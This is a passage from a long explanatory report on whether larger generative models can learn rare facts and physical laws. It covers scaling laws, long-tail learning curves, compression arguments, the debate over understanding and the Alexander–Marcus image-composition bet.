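# Can larger generative models learn rare facts and physical laws, and what does ARC show about their understanding?

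## What does the question mean, and what would count as learning or understanding?

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new text, images or video resembling the data it learned from. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text, while Sora and Veo 3 produce video. Developers build these systems through generative training rather than by entering facts or rules by hand. During training, the model predicts or reconstructs parts of a very large body of data, such as the next word of a text or the next frames of a video, and an algorithm adjusts the model based on its errors.

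For most of the past decade, developers improved generative models mainly by scaling, which means increasing their parameters, training data and training computation while leaving the method largely unchanged. Some people believe scaling will eventually give a model the rare facts that few documents mention and the physical laws that no caption states. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, recorded their slogan, "Scale is all you need." The main objection is that the data on rare things is too sparse to learn from. The strength of this objection depends on which rare things are meant and what counts as evidence of learning.

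### Prediction, loss and scaling

Software cuts text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation, before a language model receives it. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes on the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, in *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model then uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The result depends on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that set how strongly the units of the network act on one another. Some models turn images and video into tokens too. Many video generators instead learn by restoring clips with added noise.

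Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The training algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then moves on to the next batch of data.

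Developers compare models by their average loss on text excluded from training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 2026 OpenAI post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports an average loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a recent model that produced new results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki measured these losses on OpenAI's internal code, so the values do not carry over to ordinary prose.

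Loss falls with scale in a regular way. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) the fitted curves were power laws, relations in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form as

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* stands for model size, data or computation, *A* and α are positive constants, and *L*∞ is a floor below which scaling does not go, since some of any text is unpredictable. The exponent α is small. For data, the 2020 fit put it at 0.095, in a formula without a floor. At that rate doubling the data lowers the loss by about 6 percent, and halving the loss takes roughly 1,500 times as much data. The next halving costs the same multiple again. The curve for data also assumes a model large enough to make use of it: a model that is too small gains little from further text.

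The loss is an average over all tokens, so a sentence that occurs once in a trillion tokens contributes almost nothing to it. A model's loss can therefore fall exactly as the formula implies even if the model has not learned a particular rare fact.

### The long tail

Some words occur far more often than others. According to Zipf's law, an empirical approximation, the *n*th most common word occurs about 1/*n* times as often as the most common one. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the 1,000th about a thousandth as often. Facts and situations may not follow the law exactly, but their frequencies are similarly uneven.

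Suppose a collection of documents mentions one million people, the mentions follow Zipf's law, and the most famous person gets a million of them.

| Rank of the person | Mentions | Share of all mentions that go to people of lower rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 93% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 48% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0% |

Nine in ten people here have fewer than ten mentions, and those ranked below 1,000 together account for nearly half of all mentions. These people form the long tail, the many items that each appear rarely but together make up a large share of the data. If the proportions held, a collection ten times larger would raise every count tenfold. It would also add new people who appear only once.

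Each appearance of a fact in the training data is an exposure, and too few exposures probably cause some of the models' well-known weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12 percent of those about Ethiopia. Most training data comes from Western sources.

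### Arbitrary facts, regularities and rare combinations

Rarity makes some facts harder to learn than others. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish "arbitrary" facts, whose truth nobody can determine from the training data, from systematic ones such as arithmetic. Birthdays are arbitrary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Other people's birthdays don't help answer such a question, so a model whose training data didn't include the right date can only guess among 365 possible dates.

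A regularity is a rule that covers many cases, so the cases we have seen provide evidence about those we haven't. For example, someone who can apply the law of falling bodies to stones and apples can work out how an object that nobody has filmed would fall. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that people largely thought the tides, planetary orbits and falling objects on Earth were unrelated until Newton's law of gravitation covered them all. When such a law holds, a lack of data on one rare case need not matter, because data on every other case the law covers is also evidence about the rare one.

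A model may still fail to learn a rule that the data supports. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. A missing fact can't explain the error, because the question contains all the information needed to answer it.

Some rare cases are unusual combinations of familiar things. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but failed to recognise them on a beach. Photographs of cows and photographs of beaches are both common, but photographs of cows on beaches are rare. A model that can represent the cow separately from its surroundings needs no such photographs in its training data, whereas a model that has tied the two together may need many. How much of the long tail is new to a model therefore depends partly on how well it recombines what it has learned.

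These categories are not perfectly separate. A learner can usually infer one twin's birthday from the other's. It may also be able to infer the form of a physical law from examples but still need a measurement to get the value of a constant in it.

### What generative training covers in 2026

Training by prediction is now only the first stage, called pretraining. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model, partly with chosen examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, on the news site Transformer. Finished systems also use test-time computation, meaning computation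 done while answering, for instance to produce a long chain of intermediate steps. Further software around the model, called the harness, controls what information the model receives and retains and what actions it can take. A harness with web access can fetch a birthday that the model never learned.

A 2026 system's gains may therefore not come from scaling pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that improvements since January 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in 2025, with less pretraining computation than its predecessor. Pachocki himself notes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

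His figures allow a rough split between the two sources of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The evidence has weak points. The held-out data is small, OpenAI changed its tokenizer along the way, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Even a real drop in pretraining loss can come partly from better methods as well as from size. Pachocki credits the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, but doesn't separate the two.

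### Tests inside and outside the range of the data

Researchers usually test a model by splitting a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The test cases are new to the model, but they come from the same source as the training cases and share their patterns. Researchers call this an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ systematically from the training data, such as larger objects, higher speeds or unfamiliar settings.

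Geirhos and colleagues show why the difference matters with a toy example. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the shapes' positions and nothing about their outlines. A shortcut is a rule like this one, which gives right answers on the examples at hand for reasons other than the intended concept. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and the researchers could not have told them apart with any in-distribution test.

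More data of the same kind does not remove such a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets contain many opportunities for shortcuts, though greater variety can remove some of them. A model's design also affects which shortcuts it can use. A convolutional network could not have used position in this way, because it applies the same detectors at every position in an image.

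It has become hard to tell what lies outside the training range of today's largest models, because their data includes much of the public internet and developers disclose little about it. Test questions sometimes turn out to have been in the training set, a problem known as contamination. Controlled experiments with small models avoid these problems, but small models are less like the systems people use. A model can learn an arbitrary fact only if the fact was in its training data, so an out-of-distribution test can only check whether the model still produces the fact when the question takes an unfamiliar form.

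### Standards for understanding

Researchers disagree about whether any of this could amount to understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, in which 51 percent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computation, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 percent disagreed. Some opponents hold that understanding requires contact with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 1990 argument by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared a system that defines symbols only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A test score will not change the mind of someone who holds this view. Evidence can bear on the dispute only if the standard for understanding is one that a system could observably meet or miss.

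The most lenient standard is **right answers on new cases**. Keller and Eisenmann report that a framework by Huili Chen and colleagues (2026) calls such accounts "ability-based". On these accounts, a machine understands if it behaves satisfactorily and succeeds on benchmarks. A system that meets this standard can do the task over the range tested, which is often all a user needs. But its success does not show how it does the task, and so gives little assurance about cases outside that range. BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of argument comprehension. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the answer options helped to predict the correct one, and when they altered the dataset to remove those cues, BERT dropped to about chance. Mitchell and Krakauer nevertheless ask whether correlations on a vast enough scale might do everything that human understanding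 does, and whether the word "shortcut" would then still make sense. Their question is fair, but it presupposes success across the whole range of cases, which a single benchmark cannot establish.

To check whether a model gets the right answer for the right reason, a tester changes a case so that the intended concept and the suspected shortcut lead to different answers. In a classic psychological puzzle, someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the question is what they believe is inside. The psychologist Tomer Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, which could solve the original, often failed to account for the person now being able to see the popcorn. But Pi and colleagues (2025) found that many errors on Ullman's variants disappeared when the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies, so those errors came more from not knowing about transparent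 bags than from failing to represent beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann take this as a reason not to treat one failure as proof that an ability is absent, since abilities come in degrees. Passing a modified test is also inconclusive, because it rules out only the shortcuts the tester thought of.

An **internal world model** is a representation, inside a system, of a situation and its rules, from which the system can predict what happens next. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain that accuracy alone cannot establish that a system has one, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and few people would say that it had a model of the game. They require that some simple function, such as a linear one, can compute the state of the world from the network's internal activity. Researchers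 look for that function with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activity. Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can compute the same information directly from the input, since otherwise the network has contributed nothing. To show that the network uses the representation, they add, researchers should alter it and check whether the output changes accordingly.

This criterion is weaker than the definition of a world model just given because it requires only a map of the current state. It doesn't require the network to predict what an action or a force would do next, which matters most for physics. A system may also have a good map of one narrow domain and none elsewhere, or have a map and still give wrong answers because later stages of its computation override it.

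Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, connect these standards with the difference between facts and rules. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish a model that links particular facts (such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player) from one that has found a compact principle from which many facts follow. A model can learn an arbitrary fact only in the first way. With a regularity, the question is whether the model has found the principle, and merely storing many instances would fall short of that. They also argue that a single network can use both kinds of mechanism side by side, along with cruder ones, in which case its understanding has to be assessed task by task.

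The evidence bears on three claims. The first is that larger models trained on more data learn to recall rare, arbitrary facts after only a few exposures, without looking them up. The second is that scaling leads models to learn physical laws. Testing this requires motions and collisions outside the range of the training videos, since a model can imitate familiar ones without learning any law. The third is that abstraction benchmarks reveal understanding. The best known of these is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose puzzles and games require the solver to infer an unstated rule. A high score on ARC meets the standard of right answers on new cases, but it is disputed whether it shows anything more.

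## Why might predicting data teach facts and laws that nobody labelled?

People traditionally train image classifiers on labelled examples, such as a photograph of a cow with the label "cow". Generative training needs no such labels, because the model learns to predict part of the data itself, such as the next word of a text or the missing part of a video. Nobody marks which sentences state a fact or which motions obey a law, but supporters of scaling argue that a model will learn many of these facts and laws because it cannot predict the data well without them.

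### From prediction to a model of the world

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in March 2023. In Thompson's transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. Someone who has followed the clues should do this better than someone who only knows which names occur often in the book. Sutskever concludes that the better a network predicts such words, the better it understands the text.

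He calls text "a projection of the world". People write about events, places and motives, so a network that predicts their writing accurately should learn to represent what produced it. In another 2023 interview, quoted in New Savanna (2024), he says that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

Sutskever gives colour as an example of knowledge that nobody labelled. Networks trained only on text can tell that red is closer to orange than to blue. He accepts that such information reaches text slowly. A person hears roughly a billion words in a lifetime and so depends heavily on sight, but a network can read trillions. He therefore describes an exchange rate between text and images, and doubts that any knowledge is wholly out of reach for a network trained only on text.

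OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) makes a similar claim about video, that scaling generators such as Sora is a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world. Sora had no built-in notion of objects or three-dimensional space, yet its scenes mostly stayed consistent as the camera moved, and people and animals often persisted after something hid them from view. It could also show a man eating a burger and leaving bite marks. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale".

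OpenAI had little evidence for that phrase. It showed that samples improved as training computation increased, but it judged Sora's physics from selected videos and published no details of the model. It also reported that Sora failed to model shattering glass and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. More data might help with shattering glass, which is fairly rare on film, but Sora also did not always show the effects of eating correctly, even though eating is common on film.

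Written out as premises, the case for scaling is:

1. Events in the world produce text and video, and these events follow regularities.
2. The best possible predictions of text and video make use of those regularities.
3. Scaling brings models steadily closer to the best possible predictions.
4. Models get closer by learning the regularities, and not by some other means that works equally well on the training data.

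Few people dispute that the world has regularities or that using them helps prediction. The scaling laws support steady improvement, although each further gain requires much more data than the last. Most of the disagreement is over how models achieve a lower loss.

### Compression and the falling ball

Sutskever came to the idea through data compression. In Thompson's transcript, he argues that anyone who compresses data really well "must extract all the hidden secrets" in it. A model that predicts text can also be used to compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability one half takes 1 bit, one with probability one in a hundred takes 6.6 bits, and a certain one takes none. This is the training loss in different units. Adding up the loss over a whole text gives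 the size of the compressed file, provided the recipient has the same model. Training that lowers the loss on a text therefore also improves its compression.

Suppose we have 1,000 clips of a ball moving straight up or down, each with 100 frames taken a hundredth of a second apart. If we write down the ball's height in every frame, we get 100,000 numbers. Without air resistance, however, the height in every clip follows the same formula:

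$$h(t) = h_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$$

Here *h*₀ is the starting height, *v*₀ is the starting velocity and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, which is the same in every clip. We can replace each clip's 100 heights with its two starting values, so the whole collection shrinks to about 2,000 numbers plus *g* and the formula. Each additional clip adds only two numbers.

A predictor could approach this law in stages when trained on clips of a ball dropped from rest. If it predicts that the ball will stay where it was in the previous frame, its error grows to almost 10 centimetres per frame by the end of the clip. If it predicts that the ball will move as far as it did between the previous two frames, the error is about 1 millimetre every time. Because this error is constant, the predictor can remove it by adding 1 millimetre of downward movement at each step. That millimetre is *g*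 multiplied by the square of the time between frames. Each improvement lowers the loss, so the predictor ends up with the law of falling bodies even though no clip was labelled "gravity".

A list of 1,000 birthdays has no such shorter form. If all 365 days are equally likely, each birthday takes about 8.5 bits, and knowing the first 999 doesn't help predict the last. A second list of 1,000 takes another 8,500 bits. Storing a birthday can still reduce the total if many documents repeat it, because the model uses 8.5 bits to store it once and saves 8.5 bits at every mention. If the birthday occurs only once, storing it uses as many bits as it saves. The compression argument therefore gives a reason to expect a model to learn laws and frequently repeated facts, but no reason to expect it to learn an arbitrary fact from a single exposure.

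### Local rules, rare cases and short descriptions

A model can also lower its loss by learning many local rules. In the ball example, it could store several hundred clips and continue each new one by copying the most similar. This would work well for speeds within the stored range but fail for a ball thrown twice as fast as any in the clips. With the detective novel, a model might do better than chance by picking the least suspicious guest, since detective novelists like surprises.

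The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote that GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 because larger models had more data on how people use sequences of words, which helps with pattern matching (quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, 2022). He saw no sign that developers had fixed the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world".

Defenders reply that local rules improve prediction only up to a point. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a July 2026 essay, gives a hypothetical example in which doctors record the histories of patients with a new disease they do not understand. A model trained on these histories can at first improve by learning simple associations between words. To predict the next patient's outcome more accurately, it needs a model of the disease, and it could then learn something that none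 of the doctors knew. The example is a good argument that near-perfect prediction requires more than word associations, but it does not show how close real models have come to such prediction, or whether the histories contain enough information to make it possible.

In a 2022 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that pattern matching and world models are different in kind. He put Marcus's test questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. He argues that nobody would say the child lacks a component that adults have, and that she uses the same processes as adults, but less well. He thinks the brain starts by predicting simple patterns and builds layers of abstraction on top, some of which come to resemble logic.

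A single child is weak evidence, but the point about degrees is serious for everyday reasoning. Physics allows a sharper test, in which models are given cases outside the range of their training data. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* ran this test in controlled experiments and found that models imitated the closest training example.

Rare cases count for little in an average loss, which is a problem for Sutskever's own example. A novel of 100,000 words has perhaps 130,000 tokens, and only one of them is the murderer's name when it is revealed. If there are ten equally likely suspects, a model that works out the answer with certainty reduces the loss on that token by 2.3. Averaged over the book, that is about 0.00002 per token, and predicting the author's commas slightly better could lower the average by more.

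Learning a regularity helps a model predict many kinds of text. Keeping track of who knew what, and when, helps with letters, court reports and office emails, and the small gains add up. Once a model predicts common phrases almost perfectly, they produce only small corrections to the weights, and rarer material accounts for more of the remaining error. But some of that error comes from words that nobody could predict, and their noise can hide a faint pattern. None of this helps a model learn an isolated fact such as a person's birthday.

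Even if a law is the shortest description of the data, training may not find it. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, without comparing all possible descriptions to choose the shortest. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can find the shortest description of every dataset. A network with billions of weights also has ample room to store all 100,000 heights instead of learning the law.

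The strength of this objection depends on how often the model sees the same data. Large language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, so the training loss mostly measures how well they predict new text. A network that had only memorized earlier text would do this poorly. We can also measure compression without counting the network's size. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks and update them in the same way after each piece of data. The sender never has to transmit the weights, and the total message length is the sum of the losses along the way. By this measure, a very large network can compress data well if it learns quickly.

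There is also direct evidence that prediction can uncover something nobody labelled. Before the first GPT, OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Sutskever recounts in Thompson's transcript that one of its units tracked whether the review was positive or negative. But a reviewer's opinion affects the wording of almost every sentence, so a network has plenty of data to learn it from. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether prediction can teach laws that affect few examples.

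### What the critics would change

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that a generative model forced to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on the many details that are unpredictable, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. He proposes a design that converts both the present and the future into abstract representations and predicts only the representation of the future. For the ball, it could keep the height and discard the grain of the film. The design needs a safeguard to stop the network from discarding everything, which would make its predictions perfectly accurate but useless.

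LeCun's objection also applies to text, since people rarely write down the physical knowledge they all share. In September 2026 the magazine Alliancy reported, in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, that he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Sutskever's colour example partly answers the objection, because it suggests that text can reflect unstated knowledge in many indirect ways. In pixel prediction, averaging over many possible futures produces a blur. Video generators avoid this by generating one possible future, which gives a sharp picture, but the model still has to use capacity on the leaves.

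Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, accepts scaling but wants to add to it. Around 2023, he and Hu wrote in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that "further scaling is unlikely to resolve these reliability issues", meaning factual errors and unpredictable behaviour. They distinguish a world model, which holds knowledge, from an inference machine, which uses that knowledge to answer questions. The two need different sizes. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, but champion-level play requires a very large network.

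Current language models combine a world model and inference in one network, and Bengio and Hu think this leads to an overcomplicated picture of the world. They would train a compact world model on real data and a large inference network on questions put to that world model. Since a computer can generate such questions without limit, the inference network could grow very large without memorising a finite dataset. They would also build in inductive biases, or preferences for some kinds of solution, that favour reusable pieces of knowledge, causes over correlations, and an explicit measure of uncertainty. Uncertainty matters because many world models can fit the same finite data.

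Their proposal addresses the worry that training does not find the shortest description. A compact world model would still need data to learn its rules, and nobody has shown that the proposal works at the scale of today's language models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio published with colleagues in 2025, again separates a world model from an inference machine, this time mainly for safety.

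Sutskever has become less confident in scale. In a November 2025 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described pretraining data as the world as people project it onto text. But he also said that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", and he did not believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student does nearly as well after 100 hours and goes on to a better career. He added that pretraining data is finite and that the field has returned to an "age of research". His two positions are compatible, because a predictor may learn real regularities and still need far more examples than a person would, which matters most where examples are scarce.

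In 2022, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he was close to 50-50 on whether world models emerge from scaled-up pattern matching. He gave a 40 percent chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive without another major change of method. He rejected Marcus's certainty that it could not.

By February 2026 he was defending prediction on different grounds. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training by prediction to evolution. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either. He argues that prediction similarly shapes a model without determining what kind of computation it carries out. He is right that "it only predicts the next token" is a poor argument against understanding, but for the same reason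 the training task cannot establish that a model does understand.

In another 2026 essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he considers the possibility that language models do need a new paradigm. He then asks how large a change it would have to be, given that the field moved from the transformer in 2017 to chatbots in 2022 and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024.

### The bet on image models

Alexander also bet on his view. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw foxes, astronauts and lipstick, but when a prompt included an astronaut and a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. It struggled with compositionality, the ability to build a whole from its parts in the specified arrangement. As with the cows on beaches, each object was common but the combination was rare. Alexander expected slightly better language models to fix most of this. A commenter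 called Vitor replied that fixing it required "an actual internal world model" and offered to bet.

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published in July 2025, sets out the terms. The stake was $100, and the test was to use the best image generator available on 1 June 2025. It would receive five prompts, which asked for:

- a stained-glass library scene in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
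- an oil painting of a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a desert, crossed by a child on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of a fox with lipstick on, held by an astronaut in space
- a pixel-art cathedral in which a farmer holds a red basketball

The model had ten attempts at each of the five prompts. Alexander would win if at least one image was correct in every detail for three of them, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

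After only three months Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its own staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The scores rose slowly after that:

| Date | Model | Prompts met | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
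| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Grading involved some judgement. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five. GPT-4o's result was clearer because it got all five right on the first try. Scott Alexander took this as support for his view that "you just move from matching shallow patterns to deeper patterns", and that people call the patterns real understanding once they are as deep as the ones humans can match.

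In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. A developer can also fix any known failure by adding suitable examples. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

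Contamination can explain success on the five prompts but not all of the progress, because models have also correctly drawn rare combinations that nobody had published as a test in that exact form. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten tried altered versions of Marcus's 2022 challenges, including a horse riding a cowboy, and the model drew those correctly too.

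The remaining failures may have more than one cause. GPT-4o also failed on Alexander's own hardest prompt, which combined a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper headline. He suspects a limit like human working memory, but admits he cannot prove it. The commenter also reports that the model draws clocks and watches showing 10:10 whatever time the user requests, an error that prompt length does not explain. Advertisers usually photograph watches at that time, and dogs in photographs likewise nearly always have four legs. Contradicting a strong pattern in its data seems to be harder for a model than combining objects it has never seen together.

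The bet is also a poor test of scaling alone, because developers changed their methods between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI notes that for DALL-E 3 it began using a separate model to write detailed captions for the training images, and that such captions make a video generator follow prompts more faithfully. An original caption might include only the llama, whereas a detailed one could include the bell on its tail. Better captions make the relation between objects easier to learn from the same pictures. The bet's outcome therefore supports Alexander's prediction that the failures would soon disappear more than it supports the idea that size made them disappear.

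Marcus's 2022 article *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* answered "Probably so", and the lost bet did not change his mind. He now offers Alexander a harder bet. Marcus predicts that at the end of 2027 it will still be easy to find failures of compositionality that a teenager would notice, because he thinks the limitations are inherent in large language models.

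## How much data and model size does a rarer fact require in theory?

If a model needs a fixed number of exposures to learn a fact, a fact that appears a tenth as often takes ten times as much data. The data needed to learn most of the long tail also depends on how many facts there are at each level of rarity and how many of them the model can store.

### From frequencies to a learning curve

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner that is little more than a lookup table. It stores every item it meets together with the correct answer, and it fails only on items it has never met. Its expected error after *n* examples is therefore the probability that the next item is new:

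$$E_n = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n$$

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that an example concerns item *k*, and (1 − *p*ₖ)ⁿ is the probability that none of *n* examples does. If there are 1,000 equally common items, the error falls exponentially with the number of examples, from about 37 percent after 1,000 to under 1 percent after 5,000.

A long tail makes learning much slower. Suppose the item of rank *k* has a frequency proportional to *k* to the power −(1 + *a*), where *a* is a positive constant. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also replaces Hutter's single exposure with a threshold of τ exposures, since neural networks usually need more than one. The learning curve then follows in three steps.

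1. Among *n* examples, item *k* appears about *n* × *p*ₖ times.
2. The rarest item the model learns is the one that appears just τ times. Setting *n* × *p*ₖ equal to τ and solving for the rank gives a value *K* proportional to (*n*/τ) to the power 1/(1 + *a*).
3. The unlearned share is the combined frequency of all items beyond *K*. Adding them up gives a total proportional to *K* to the power −*a*.

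Putting the second step into the third gives

$$\text{unlearned share} \;\propto\; n^{-a/(1+a)}$$

With *a* = 0.5 the exponent is one third, so halving the unlearned share takes 2³ = 8 times as much data. The numbers below are for a threshold of 100 exposures.

| Examples | Rank of the rarest item learned | Share of future examples about unlearned items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24,000 | 0.49% |
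| 8 billion | 98,000 | 0.24% |
| 64 billion | 392,000 | 0.12% |

The threshold does not affect the exponent. A model that needed 1,000 exposures instead of 100 would follow a curve of the same shape but need ten times as much data at every point.

Model size may become the limit before data does. If every item takes up the same number of parameters, a model with four times the parameters stores four times as many items. The unlearned share is proportional to *K* to the power −*a*, so this increase halves the unlearned share when *a* = 0.5. The model needs about 4.6 times the parameters to store a single fact that is ten times rarer, because it also stores all the more common facts.

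The formula also applies outside neural networks. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), researchers studying people doing debugging, assembly and repair work had independently found the same relation between the two exponents.

### How far the assumptions hold

The result is most sensitive to *a*, and 0.5 is only a convenient value. Michaud and colleagues measured how loss fell with size in Pythia, a family of open language models, and found an exponent of about 0.083. If that is the value of *a*, halving the part of the loss that scaling can remove takes about 4,200 times the parameters, or about 8,500 times the data. The formula doesn't cover *a* = 0, the value in this report's earlier table of a million people. In that table, reducing the share of mentions unlearned from 48 percent to 24 percent means extending learning from rank 1,000 to about rank 32,000,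 which takes 32 times as much data.

Michaud and colleagues call the items quanta, meaning indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a model either has or lacks. They tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network received a string of 100 bits and had to work out whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with *a* = 0.4. The network learned each subtask fairly abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the learning curve averaged over all 500 was smooth. When the network saw each example only once, a subtask ten times rarer took about six and a half times as long to learn, somewhat less than the ten times that the theory implies.

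Real language models fit the theory less well. For some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at a certain model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting each of these tokens depends on many quanta. They also acknowledge that learning may be gradual, and call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. They then grouped 10,000 of the smallest Pythia model's predictions by the weights involved in each. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with an expected 1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this result only weakly supports the theory.

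The theory also predicts that loss should fall more slowly with data than with parameters. The 2020 scaling-law fits showed the opposite, with exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. Michaud and colleagues compared results from several studies and found them too messy to settle the matter. The theory treats data and parameters as separate limits, but in practice larger networks learn more from the same data.

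The effect of size has other explanations. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that a language model represents many more features than its width, the number of values it uses to describe each token, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. This interference adds a part of the loss that is inversely proportional to the width. On this account, a larger model improves partly by reducing interference between features, rather than by adding new ones.

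Hutter calls his learner "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but he believes it captures a true reason for the scaling laws.

### Scaling as learning ever rarer features

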